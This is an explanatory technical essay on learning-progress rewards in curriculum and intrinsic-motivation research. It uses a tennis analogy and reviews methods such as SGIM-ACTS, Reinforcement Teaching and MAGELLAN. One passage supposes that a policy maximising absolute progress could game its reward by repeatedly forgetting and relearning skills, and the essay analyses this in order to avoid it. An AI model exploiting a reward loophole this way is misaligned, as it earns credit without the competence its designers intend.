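Dividing progress by cost can rank the options wrongly when progress is negative, as it might be for a while after a coach changes a player's grip. In the table, the lesson does more harm than practice and also costs more, yet division ranks it higher, because dividing its loss by 2 halves it. SGIM-STAR's scaling factor fails in a similar way. The SGIM-ACTS selection rule makes the error worse, because it subtracts the lowest interest from every option's interest. If these were the player's only two options, the interest of practice would drop to zero and she would choose the lesson whenever she followed her interest.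 The progress formula that Nguyen and Oudeyer print can never be negative, so it would hide the problem, but the sigmoid they seem to have intended would not hide it. Treating negative progress as zero before dividing would avoid the reversal.

When progress is positive, whether to divide it by the cost or subtract the cost from it depends on what the cost stands for. Division suits a limited budget. If a two-hour lesson brings a gain of 0.3 and two one-hour practice sessions bring about 0.4, division correctly favours practice. Subtraction suits a cost that matters in its own right, such as a neighbour's annoyance. It can also reject every option, which division never does. Suppose the player has almost mastered her game, so that a lesson brings 0.003 and an hour of practice brings 0.001. Division still favours the lesson, at 0.0015 per hour against 0.001. If each unit of cost is worth 0.05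 of progress, subtraction gives both options a negative value, so she can stop.

### What the rewards add up to

If progress is a reward, the learner's purpose is whatever the total measures. Let $C_t$ be its competence after episode $t$, and let the reward be the signed change, $r_t = C_t - C_{t-1}$. Over $T$ episodes, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (C_1 - C_0) + (C_2 - C_1) + \dots + (C_T - C_{T-1}) = C_T - C_0 .$$

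Total learning progress is final competence minus initial competence. Since the learner can't change its initial competence, maximising total progress over a fixed period is the same as maximising competence at the end of it. The learner gains nothing by getting worse and then improving again, because the negative reward for the decline cancels the reward for the recovery.

Absolute learning progress, which SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS use, doesn't have this property. A player whose serve improves from 50% success to 90% and then falls back to 50% earns 0.4 on the way up and 0.4 on the way down, for a total of 0.8, though she is no better than before. A player who improves to 90% and stays there earns only 0.4. A reward that counts gains and ignores losses has a milder version of the same flaw, since the player can earn 0.4 again each time she relearns the serve.

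This loophole did little harm in the experiments because those learners chose one activity at a time. A learner that follows absolute progress returns to a skill it is losing, but it cannot work out that losing a skill would increase its reward. A policy trained to maximise total absolute progress could discover this. If its neural network forgets one skill while practising another, it could keep earning reward by alternating between the two. A designer could avoid this by using absolute progress to choose what to practise and signed progress as the reward for training a policy.

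Adjusting signed progress for cost can reopen the loophole. Suppose the player's serve improves from 50% to 90% through practice, at a cost of 1, then falls back during lessons with a bad coach, at a cost of 2.

| Reward | While the serve improves | While it gets worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Absolute progress | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gains only | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
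| Signed progress divided by cost | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Signed progress minus 0.05 per unit of cost | +0.35 | −0.50 | −0.15 |

Dividing progress by cost gives her a total reward of 0.20 for ending at the competence she started with, because it shrinks the penalty for the competence she loses with the expensive coach. If the cost is subtracted instead, her total reward is always her change in competence minus everything she spent. That is a sensible quantity to maximise, and it is the best argument for subtracting the cost if progress is to serve as a reward and not only as a way of ranking options.

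The squashing function in SGIM-ACTS causes a similar problem. In the sigmoid version, ten small improvements with a scaled size of 1 give a reward of about 0.46 each, or 4.6 in total. One collapse of size 10 undoes them all but subtracts just under 1. Squashing can therefore give a positive total reward for slow gains followed by a sudden loss.

A subtler problem arises when progress is measured only on the goal the robot has just practised. Suppose the player raises her serve from 50% to 90%, and then an hour on her backhand brings it back down to 50% without her noticing. When she returns to the serve, she measures 50% before practising and 90% afterwards, and earns another 0.4. Each reward was signed and measured accurately, but her rewards for the serve now total 0.8 for a real gain of 0.4. She could fix this by comparing each new result with the last one she recorded for the same stroke.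 The drop would then count against her, although it would be hard to tell which activity had caused it.

If the learner discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, as reinforcement learners usually do, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(C_t - C_{t-1}) = \gamma^{T-1}C_T - C_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}C_t .$$

The last term rewards competence along the way, and early competence most of all. The learner still cannot gain by forgetting, because a higher $C_t$ at any point raises the total. Suppose one coach raises a beginner's success rate from 0 to 50% in the first episode, after which it stays there, and another produces no improvement for nine episodes, then raises it from 0 to 80% in the tenth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first coach yields a total reward of 0.50 and the second $0.8 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.31. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second yields about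 0.73, more than the first. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore affects which teachers a robot prefers, even if their costs are equal.

### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) rewarded the teacher, rather than the student, for the student's learning progress. The teacher was a reinforcement learning program that observed another program, the student, as it learned and adjusted the student's training, for example by changing where the student started in a maze. After each adjustment, the student trained some more and the teacher received a reward.

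An earlier method gave the teacher −1 for every step until the student's performance $m$ reached a threshold $m^*$, so the best teacher was the fastest. Lewandowski and colleagues added the student's progress, the change in $m$ since the last step. If the student needs $N$ steps, the total is

$$-N + (m_N - m_0).$$

They conclude from a known result about rewards of this form that the extra term leaves the best teaching policy unchanged. The formula shows how closely this holds. The starting performance $m_0$ is fixed, so the extra term can affect the choice of policy only through how far past the threshold the student finishes. If performance lies between 0 and 1, this difference can only decide between plans that take about equally long. It could matter more if performance had no upper limit.

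The progress term helps because it gives feedback sooner. A teacher whose students all fail to reach the threshold gets the same total reward every time, so it can't tell which of its decisions were good. With the progress term, it learns immediately whether an adjustment made the student better or worse. The robot with the joystick had the same problem when almost every movement earned no reward.

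Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a program had to find its way through four connected rooms, and the teacher chose its starting position. In the other, a simulated arm had to reach for targets, and the teacher chose which goals it practised. They measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns faster or ends up better, and averaged it over 10 runs.

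| Teacher's reward | Four rooms | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold plus progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Threshold only | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| A variant of the threshold reward from earlier work | 23.6 | 14.2 |

The progress reward was significantly better in every comparison except the one with the earlier variant in the four rooms.

These teachers had two advantages over a curious robot. Each of their training episodes was one student's complete education, and simulated students are easy to produce, so the teachers could practise on many of them. They also had a target task, and their reward depended on the student's performance on that task, so they earned nothing by improving the student at an irrelevant exercise. A robot without a set task would need to measure its competence over all its goals after every exchange. On physical hardware, this could take longer than the exchange.

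Lewandowski and colleagues also point out that plain progress gives the same reward for improving from 50% to 60% as from 80% to 90%, although the later gain is usually harder. They suggest measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, which they write as $\log(1-m)$, where $m$ is the student's performance. This quantity falls as the student improves, so it needs a minus sign. With that correction, going from 50% to 60% earns 0.22 and going from 80% to 90% earns 0.69, and the total reward still depends only on the first and last performance. On this scale, a robot might keep asking an expert for help with the last few errors, when plain progress would have led it to do something else.

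When the scale of the scores changes during training, they suggest a cruder reward of 1 for any improvement and −1 for any decline. They note that this reward no longer has the form their guarantee depends on. For example, ten tiny gains followed by one complete collapse would earn a total reward of +9.

### When the steepest gain is the best plan

Since training a full policy takes so much experience, it matters whether a one-step choice would do nearly as well. Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer studied this in 2012 as the *strategic student problem*. A student with limited time and several topics to learn has to decide how much time to spend on each topic, or which learning method to use, to get the highest average score at the end. Lopes and Montesano list the choice between a teacher and self-exploration as one instance of the problem.

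If a learner gains less from every topic the longer she studies it, she should always work on the topic whose learning curve is currently steepest. A progress rule leads to the same choice, provided the curves are smooth enough for recent progress to predict the next gain. She starts with the easier topics and moves on to harder ones as her gains shrink, and if she has very little time, she never studies some topics. This gives a reason for the easy-to-hard order that the curious robots followed.

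The player's strokes show where the advice works and where it fails. The numbers are invented and represent the gain from each successive hour with a coach.

| Stroke | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backhand | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Volley | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Topspin serve | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With four hours and only the backhand and volley to learn, she takes the largest gain each hour by alternating between the two strokes, and improves by 0.77 in total, which no other plan beats. If she can also learn the serve, three hours on it and one on the backhand bring 0.90, but a player who looks only one hour ahead never starts on the serve, because its first hour brings nothing. With only three hours, she would be right to ignore the serve, since it would bring 0.60 and the other two strokes 0.65.

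The mathematical condition is diminishing returns, meaning that an item of data never becomes more useful because the learner already has other data. If this holds and more data never hurts, always taking the largest immediate gain achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Lopes and Montesano warn that without diminishing returns, the same approach can be exponentially bad, and worse than exploring at random.

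Demonstrations often fit the condition, since each repetition adds less than the one before. Advice that depends on other skills, such as a task breakdown, does not fit, because it becomes more useful once the learner has those skills. Nguyen cites a similar finding by Fagard and colleagues (2016) that demonstrations helped children use a tool from the age of 18 months but did not help younger ones. A learner that tried such help too early would record no progress and have to rediscover its value by chance.

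Designers of tutoring software face the same problem when one topic prepares for another, as addition does for multiplication. *EduQate* (2024) criticises earlier bandit tutors for assuming that topics are independent. It represents links between topics as a network and uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that can count later benefits, to choose what a student studies next. Nguyen and a colleague instead analysed students' scores for signs that one exercise was a prerequisite for another, so that a tutor choosing exercises by progress could take the order into account.

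Forgetting also breaks the condition of diminishing returns, because a review may be worth more after a longer history of lessons. Krause, Perona and colleagues studied how to teach several concepts to a forgetful learner in limited time. Their teacher always picks the concept with the largest immediate gain. They could still guarantee a good result, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how far the problem departs from diminishing returns.

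A real learner doesn't know its learning curves in advance, so it also has to sample options that look unpromising. Lopes and Oudeyer used a bandit algorithm for this. It combines several "experts", each of which tracks the recent quality of every choice, and learns which expert to trust. It can detect that a curve has become steep, but it can't predict that a curve will become steep after two more hours of little progress.

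### Motives other than learning

People turn to others for reasons besides learning. The player may book a lesson because she enjoys the coach's company, wants his approval or promised to come. An account of social interaction based on learning progress leaves out these motives. Nguyen accepts that it is incomplete. She notes that imitation is often a way of communicating, and plans to add further motives, including homeostatic drives, which keep quantities such as energy within comfortable limits.

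She responds by including these motives in $\kappa$, making the weight depend on the learner's other drives instead of setting it arbitrarily. The form of the formula stays the same, and the weight is higher for a teacher the learner likes.

A weight that multiplies progress can change the strength of the motive to learn, but it can't add a different motive. If the player has stopped improving with her coach, her progress is 0, so her reward is 0 however much she likes him. Under the formula she would stop going, although many people would continue. If a new grip is temporarily making her worse, a progress of −0.1 gives a reward of −0.1 with a weight of 1 and −0.3 with a weight of 3, so the more she likes him, the more strongly the formula discourages her from going.

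Adding the other motives to progress would avoid both results:

$$\text{reward} = \text{progress} - \text{cost} + \text{value of company, approval and so on}.$$

This would still satisfy the reward hypothesis, since the learner would be maximising one number. But learning progress would be only one part of the reward, and the designer would have to decide how to weigh it against good company. Nguyen's formula avoids that decision only because such motives have no effect in it when progress is zero.

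Nguyen hopes to determine the weight by studying people with a robot coach that supervises exercises for low-back pain. In an earlier project, 12 patients used such a coach daily for three weeks, and the dataset has 2,622 exercise recordings, 1,881 of them from patients. Medical staff marked the errors, when they happened and which part of the body caused them. These recordings could show whether a patient is improving from session to session. To find out why a patient would want to see the coach again, the researchers would also need to record when patients chose to use it and when they preferred to exercise alone.

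## Estimating learning progress from data

So far, the tennis player has been given the progress figures she uses to choose between strokes and coaches. A real learner must estimate them from a record of its own attempts. That record cannot show how much the learner would improve by practising something next, so nearly every method uses the learner's recent improvement instead.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write the substitution as

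$$P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g) \;\approx\; P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g),$$

where $P_t(g)$ is the learner's chance of success at goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training. The left side is its progress over the next $k$ episodes, and the right side is its progress over the last $k$. The two agree while a skill is rising steadily. They differ when the skill levels off, because the recent past still shows a rise, and when it is about to take off, because the past shows nothing. As Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out, even a perfectly accurate measure of past progress describes the learner as it used to be.

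The learner doesn't know $P_t(g)$ either. It can only count its successes, and such counts vary by chance.

### Progress that is only noise

Fournier and colleagues had CLIC compare its success rate over the last 100 attempts at an object with its rate over the 100 before. Suppose the tennis player hits her target with exactly half of her backhands and is not improving. In 100 shots she might easily hit 45 or 55. If her true success rate is $p$ and each window holds $l$ attempts, the difference between two windows has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/l}$, which is 0.071 here. Absolute learning progress drops the sign, so chance gains and chance losses both count as progress. Their average size is

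$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{l}} \approx 0.80 \times 0.071 \approx 0.056 .$$

She therefore records average progress of about 0.056 while learning nothing. Her measured progress is exactly zero on a stroke she always or never misses, and the false progress is about 0.034 at a steady success rate of 10% or 90%. Absolute progress therefore draws a learner towards activities it succeeds at about half the time, whether or not it is improving.

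This can outweigh real learning. Suppose she is stuck at 50% on three strokes, always misses two others, and has improved by 0.10 on a sixth. The measured progress on the three stuck strokes would typically total about 0.17. Under the rule that CURIOUS and CLIC use, with 20% of choices random, she would spend about 60% of her practice on those three and about 33% on the improving stroke. Always choosing the stroke with the highest figure can be worse. If she had 20 strokes, all steady at 50%, the highest figure would be about 0.15 on average, which is more than the 0.10 from real improvement.

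Counting only gains halves the false progress, to 0.028 at a steady 50%. *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say, Ada and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot arm that learns to predict what happens when it pushes, hits or stacks objects. The method fits a straight line to a task's last five errors and takes the line's steepness as progress if the errors are falling, or zero if they are rising. A task the arm is forgetting therefore gets practice only through the 10% of choices that the program makes at random.

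The player could also set a threshold and ignore any smaller difference. At a steady 50% success rate, a difference larger than 0.14 arises by chance only about one time in twenty, but with a threshold of 0.14 she would also ignore her real gain of 0.10.

### How long a record to use

A longer window makes real progress easier to see because it reduces the noise and the learner improves more from one window to the next. In the table's example, the player's success rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every shot.

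| Attempts in each window | Real progress shown | Average false progress at a steady 50% | Attempts needed for one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.113 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 200 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.028 | 800 |

Windows of 25 shots are too short to distinguish the player's real gain from noise. Windows of 400 show it clearly, but the first estimate needs 800 shots, and at this rate she goes from 10% to 90% in that time, so she has little left to learn. Long windows are also slow to show that learning has stopped. After her backhand levels off, windows of 100 still show progress until she has hit another 200 shots.

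Many methods use a moving average in place of fixed windows. In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026), a program tracks how often simulated robots complete each step of a task. After each batch of episodes it updates its running success rate $r$ with the new rate $u$:

$$r \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, r + \alpha\, u .$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the newest batch counts for 10% of the estimate and a batch ten rounds older for about 3.5%. Old results fade instead of dropping out all at once, but the trade-off remains: a small $\alpha$ makes the average slow to reflect changes, and a large one makes it noisy. The program uses $r$ to judge how difficult each step is. A learner would compare the current $r$ with an earlier one to estimate learning progress.

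The learner can also get more information from each attempt by measuring how far it missed. A ball that lands ten centimetres from the target and one that lands three metres away are both misses, but the first is a better shot. The SGIM robots score each attempt by its distance from the goal, so they can detect improvement before their success rate changes.

Exploration also distorts the record, because the success rate depends on how often the learner experiments. Suppose the player's usual backhand succeeds 80% of the time and the unfamiliar swings she tries succeed 10% of the time. If half her shots are experiments, she succeeds 45% of the time. If she cuts experiments to a fifth of her shots, her rate rises to 66%, although neither kind of shot has improved. CURIOUS avoids this by testing itself in episodes without random variation. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues,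 2024) likewise estimates a robot's competence only from attempts in which it used the best settings it knew.

### Starting from zero

If a learner has failed every attempt at an activity, its estimated progress on that activity is zero, and the estimate can stay at zero after learning has begun. A robot whose chance of success has risen from 0% to 0.5% still has about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

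Random choices are the usual remedy, and they are slow when there are many activities. Pappalardo and colleagues instead ask a large language model, before training starts, which activities the learner is likely to be ready for. They tested this in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures, with 256 goals described in words. For each goal $m$, the model names a few other goals $s$ that the learner would normally be able to reach before practice on $m$ began to pay off, and gives each a weight $E(s,m)$. The estimated readiness for $m$ is

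$$f(m) = E(\bot, m) + \sum_{s} E(s,m)\,\hat P(s),$$

where $\hat P(s)$ is the learner's current success rate at $s$ and $E(\bot,m)$ is a weight for goals that a beginner can learn directly. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the model thinks a topspin serve depends on a reliable toss (weight 0.6) and a flat serve (0.4). If the player succeeds at these 90% and 50% of the time, her readiness is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, although she has never landed a topspin serve.

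The language model also maps which goals help with which others. The learner then gives more weight to progress on a goal if that goal leads to others it has not yet mastered. In this version, the learner bases 80% of its choices on this weighted progress and 10% on readiness, and picks goals at random for the other 10%.

Pappalardo and colleagues ran each method five times on four difficult targets, including reaching a dungeon, collecting 64 pieces of wood and placing a furnace. The table shows the average success rate after about 1.5 billion steps.

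| Target | Absolute learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Wood | 0% | 17% |
| Furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the learner with the added judgements reached that level sooner. A learner that practised only the target failed at all four.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Only the target mattered in these runs, so the plain progress rule chose at random among the other 255 goals. When all 256 goals counted equally, both methods reached about the same final level, unless the learner could also use skills it already had as ready-made steps. In that case, the new method reached 31.3% average success, against 25.5% for plain progress.

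Most of the benefit came from the map of which goals help with others. Without it, no learner succeeded at the wood or furnace targets. The readiness estimate mainly made improvements come earlier. When Pappalardo and colleagues scrambled the map's labels, the learner kept part of its advantage. In the successful dungeon and furnace runs they examined, the scrambled maps happened to give a high value to a real stepping stone, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

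### When practising one thing changes another

*Competence transfer* is a gain or loss in competence on one goal caused by practising another. Losses can occur when one neural network holds many skills. Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the activity with the most progress of its own is the best rule if three conditions hold: all activities matter equally, practising one does not affect the others, and it does not affect how well later practice works. The last two conditions usually do not hold for a neural network.

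A learner can detect transfer accurately by re-testing every goal at intervals, but with 25,000 goals, a single attempt at each takes 25,000 episodes. Estimating success rates would take many attempts at each goal.

Most learners therefore update a goal's record only when they practise it. Like the player whose serve got worse while she worked on her backhand, they don't notice a loss until they return to the goal. A gain from other practice can also mislead them. If the player's volley has improved from 40% to 70% because of other exercises, she will measure progress of 0.30 over her next hundred volleys. She will then keep practising volleys, although the improvement happened earlier and she may have nothing more to gain.

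Self-test results go out of date when a robot has many activities and uses only a small share of its episodes for testing. If a robot has 20 activities and uses 10% of its episodes to test itself on one of them at random, it tests each activity about once every 200 episodes, so filling a window of 100 tests for each activity takes about 20,000 episodes.

Pooling similar goals into groups gives each estimate more data, but it can hide changes within a group. Suppose the player keeps one record for all her serves. If her flat serve rises from 50% to 70% while her topspin serve falls from 50% to 30%, the average stays at 50% and her measured progress is zero. Gaven and colleagues add that grouping assumes nothing transfers between groups. In the SGIM robots, the learner draws its own group boundaries, which works when a goal is a point in space. Goals written in words have no such geometry,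 so an expert usually has to group them.

*Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (2025) groups tasks more flexibly, using a network of probabilities that links tasks to the skills they require. Success on one task raises the estimates of the skills it uses, and so the expected success rate on other tasks that need them. The learner's progress on a task is the change in this expected rate from one round of training to the next, with some smoothing.

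Say and colleagues address forgetting through the way they schedule training. They compared a learner that switched between tasks according to progress with learners that trained on each task in one long block, covering every possible order of tasks. The learner that switched did better overall. Returning to a task often protects the skill because the network never trains for long on anything else, so the estimate of progress does not have to detect forgetting.

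### MAGELLAN: a language model that predicts its own competence

MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, estimates learning progress on goals written in words without testing every goal or needing an expert to group them. The learner is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. It reads a description of a scene and a goal, chooses actions, and learns from success or failure through reinforcement learning.

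A second copy of the model learns to predict whether the first will succeed. It takes the goal and the scene as input, and a small added network turns its internal representation into a predicted success rate $C_{\theta}(g)$, where $\theta$ is the predictor's parameters. It is trained on the goals and results of the last 5,000 episodes, with recent ones weighted more heavily. Because the model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, a success at growing a carrot also raises the predicted success rate for growing a tomato.

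MAGELLAN also stores earlier versions of the predictor. To estimate progress on a goal, it puts the same goal to the current version and to one from 100 updates ago:

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\rvert .$$

Suppose the old version gives "grow tomato" a 20% chance of success and the current one gives it 55%. The estimated progress is 0.35, even if the learner has never attempted that goal. The learner then picks goals with probability proportional to this estimate, except for a share of random choices that falls from 100% at the start to 20% at the end.

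Part of the difference between two predictions can come from the predictor becoming more accurate. At the start of training, MAGELLAN gives every goal a success rate of about 50%. When it learns that a goal is impossible, its prediction falls from 50% towards 0, and absolute progress counts this fall as progress, although the learner could never reach the goal. The random choices at the start limit the effect of this error because the learner is not yet following the estimates.

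#### The Little-Zoo world

Gaven and colleagues designed a text world called Little-Zoo to test this. The learner can grasp objects, water a seed to grow a plant, feed a grown plant to a young herbivore, and feed a grown herbivore to a young carnivore. Grasping takes two actions and growing a carnivore takes ten. Each goal pairs an instruction with a set of objects, and most combinations are impossible. For example, the learner cannot complete "Grow lion" in a scene without water.

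Of MAGELLAN's training goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. A set of 25,000 goals contained about 32 carnivore goals. MAGELLAN received no information about which goals belonged to which category.

They compared it with four standard ways of estimating absolute learning progress (ALP). "EK" stands for expert knowledge, here groups matching the four categories, plus one group for all the impossible goals.

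| Method | Where the competence estimate comes from | Extra test episodes | Groups from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Tests of every goal at intervals | Very many | No |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Tests of random goals from each group | Many | Yes |
| Online-ALP | Practice on that goal only | None | No |
| EK-Online-ALP | Practice on any goal in the group | None | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | Prediction from the text of the goal and scene | None | No |

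#### How accurate the estimates were

The first experiment used sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, with 50,000 training episodes for each set. To get reference values, Gaven and colleagues tested each of the five goal groups 2,048 times after every 1,000 training episodes, which is more than ten test episodes per training episode. MAGELLAN needed no tests, and its estimates were about as close to the reference values as those of the method that pooled practice by expert-defined group.

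The MAGELLAN study never ran Eval-ALP, because testing every goal would have taken too much computation even for the smallest set, and assumed that its error was zero. The reference gives only one figure per group, so the study averaged MAGELLAN's predictions over each group before comparing them, and errors on individual goals could have cancelled out. The experiment shows that MAGELLAN tracks each group well, but it is weaker evidence of MAGELLAN's accuracy on a single goal.

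#### Whether better estimates led to better learning

In the main experiment, the learner trained eight times with each method, each time on 25,000 goals for 500,000 episodes. Every 5,000 episodes, the researchers tested it on 64 achievable goals from each category. MAGELLAN was the only method that reached at least 90% success in all four categories without using groups of goals defined by experts. It mastered the categories significantly sooner than Online-ALP or a learner that chose goals at random.

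Online-ALP fell behind partly because there were so many goals. If the learner had spread its 500,000 episodes evenly, each goal would have received 20 attempts, but Online-ALP keeps up to 100 results per goal and compares the newer half with the older half. It had too little data on most goals to estimate learning progress. It returned mostly to goals it had already tried, and stayed on one category for a long time before moving to the next.

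EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN, although their estimates of learning progress were similar. Gaven and colleagues attribute this to how each method makes its random choices. MAGELLAN picks from the whole set of goals, so only about one in a thousand of its random choices is a carnivore goal, compared with one in five for EK-Online-ALP, which picks a random group first. Even with a good estimate of progress, the learner still needs a first success by chance, and the expert groups made that far more likely.

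The comparison left out both methods that rely on separate tests. It shows that MAGELLAN beats the methods that don't need them, but not how it would compare with a learner that had the resources to test itself on every goal.

#### New goals

Gaven and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted success on goals the learner had never practised. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over all of training.

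| Category | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Growing plants | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Growing herbivores | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Growing carnivores | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Online-ALP assigns a success rate of zero to any goal it has not tried. This estimate was accurate for the carnivore goals only because the learner it trained never mastered them. MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP overestimated how well their learners would do on new carnivore goals.

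In a final test, the researchers replaced every goal with a new one partway through training. If the learner was improving on carnivore goals when the goals changed, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new carnivore goals and did as well as EK-Online-ALP, while Online-ALP had to start its estimates again. If the learner was not improving at anything, none of the methods had informative estimates, and EK-Online-ALP found the next category fastest because of its expert-defined groups.

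The predictor needed to be able to adjust its own representation of the goals. When Gaven and colleagues kept the original language model fixed and trained only the small network on top, the learner got no further than growing plants. When the learner and the predictor shared the same adjustable part, the learner mastered growing herbivores but not carnivores.

Little-Zoo suits this method unusually well because goals with similar wording need similar actions. The results would be weaker where the wording is a poor guide to what the learner has to do, as with "land the ball on the red mark" and "land the ball on the blue mark" when only one of the marks is within reach.

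### Predicting progress before it happens

Kumar and colleagues model how practice improves a skill, instead of assuming that the future will resemble the past. Their robot already knows how to pick, place and sweep, but has to learn good settings for its surroundings, such as where to grip a toy. It treats each attempt as a weighted coin toss, where the chance of success is its competence at the skill. It represents its belief about that competence with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability.

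The robot starts with a Beta(10, 1) belief about its success rate on each skill, which has a mean of 10/11, or 91%. Successes add to the first number and failures to the second, so after five failures in a row the mean is still 10/16, or 63%. This optimism gives the robot a reason to keep trying a new skill after early failures, which a count of successes alone would not. The robot then fits a curve relating competence to the number of practice attempts and uses it to predict its competence after one more attempt. The predicted progress is the difference between that value and its current estimated competence.

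The robot also works out how much that progress would improve its chance of completing a job. If a job needs three skills with competences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance is 0.405. Raising the weakest skill by 0.1 brings this to 0.486, while raising one of the others by 0.1 brings it to only 0.45. The same gain in competence therefore helps almost twice as much when it is in the weakest skill.

In three simulated worlds, with ten runs each, this robot needed less practice than the alternatives, including one that practised whichever skill had the highest predicted gain, regardless of the job. A real robot with an arm was tested on two jobs, five times each. After 240 actions, its success rate rose from 0 to 80% at placing a ball on a sloping table and from 53% to 93% at tidying toys. These trials did not compare it with any other method.

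Forecasting how a skill would improve mattered more than using elaborate statistics. Kumar and colleagues first fitted their model with a full Bayesian procedure, but switched to a simple sliding window over recent attempts, which worked at least as well. The model assumes that practice never makes a skill worse, so the robot cannot predict that it will forget one.

A forecast that looks one attempt ahead can still mislead. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills. Each starts with a 10% success rate, which rises by 10 percentage points with every practice attempt. Skill 1 alone earns a reward of 1, while skills 2 and 3, used in sequence, earn a reward of 4. The robot has 20 attempts.

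| Practise once | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Skill 2 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08 |
| Skill 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08 |

A robot that looks one attempt ahead practises skill 1 and earns a reward of 1. If it plans all 20 attempts, it can master the other two skills in 18 attempts and earn 4. Vats and colleagues' robot does this by extending each skill's recent average gain, up to a limit of 100%, and finding the best way to divide the whole budget. On a real kitchen task, it learned to use a toaster when it had 30 attempts, and to open and close a microwave, for a higher reward, when it had 60.

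They also tested Kumar and colleagues' method on a simulated job that needed up to ten skills in a row. It did worse than random practice because its predicted gain was sometimes zero for every skill. Improving one skill does little for a long sequence when several others almost always fail. Vats and colleagues' method avoids this by looking further ahead, but it needs roughly correct starting estimates of how fast each skill improves. If those are too optimistic, the robot may spend its whole budget on a plan it cannot finish learning.

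Two other recent estimators deal with a learner that keeps changing. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a method for training language models, stores three numbers for each training problem: the expected learning signal, the uncertainty about it, and the weight of the evidence so far. A small weight lets new results change the estimate quickly, which helps when the old results came from a much weaker model. Storing the uncertainty separately also lets an estimate of 0.056 from a handful of attempts count for less than the same estimate from thousands.

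Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains a network to predict how often an agent will fail at a goal after it has had several episodes to adapt. Only the last few episodes enter the score, so early failures do not count. The agent then practises goals of medium difficulty. This method estimates difficulty rather than progress, but unlike a before-and-after comparison, it accounts for attempts that may help only later.

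### Which teacher earned the progress

Teachers make learning progress harder to estimate, because the learner must split its data between strategies as well as goals. An SGIM-ACTS robot with seven strategies and 20 regions keeps 140 progress averages, and 120 of them involve a teacher. If each average needed 200 attempts, as CLIC's windows do, the robot would need 28,000 attempts, but the whole ball experiment lasted 8,000. SGIM-ACTS needs far fewer because it measures distances and averages only its latest scores, which leaves the estimates noisy. Even five episodes for each average that involves a teacher would mean 600 requests for help.

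Even with more data, the learner may credit the wrong strategy. Suppose the player's backhand has been stuck at 40% and her coach shows her a new grip. The grip feels awkward, and she is no better by the end of the lesson. She then practises it alone for three days.

| Session | Strategy | Success before | Success after | Progress credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Practice alone | 40% | 40% | Practice: 0 |
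| Tuesday | Lesson with the coach | 40% | 40% | Coach: 0 |
| Wednesday | Practice alone | 40% | 50% | Practice: +0.10 |
| Thursday | Practice alone | 50% | 60% | Practice: +0.10 |
| Friday | Practice alone | 60% | 70% | Practice: +0.10 |

Practice gets an average credit of 0.075 per session and the coach gets none, so under the SGIM-ACTS rule she stops booking lessons and will practise alone the next time she is stuck. Yet without the lesson she would have stayed at 40%.

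The opposite mistake is just as easy. If she is already improving by 0.05 a session and books a coach who only watches, he gets credit for the 0.05. What she needs to know is the difference between two futures, of which she can live only one. If $C_{t+h}$ is her competence $h$ sessions later, the benefit of asking at time $t$ is

$$E[\,C_{t+h} \mid \text{ask at } t\,] - E[\,C_{t+h} \mid \text{practise at } t\,] .$$

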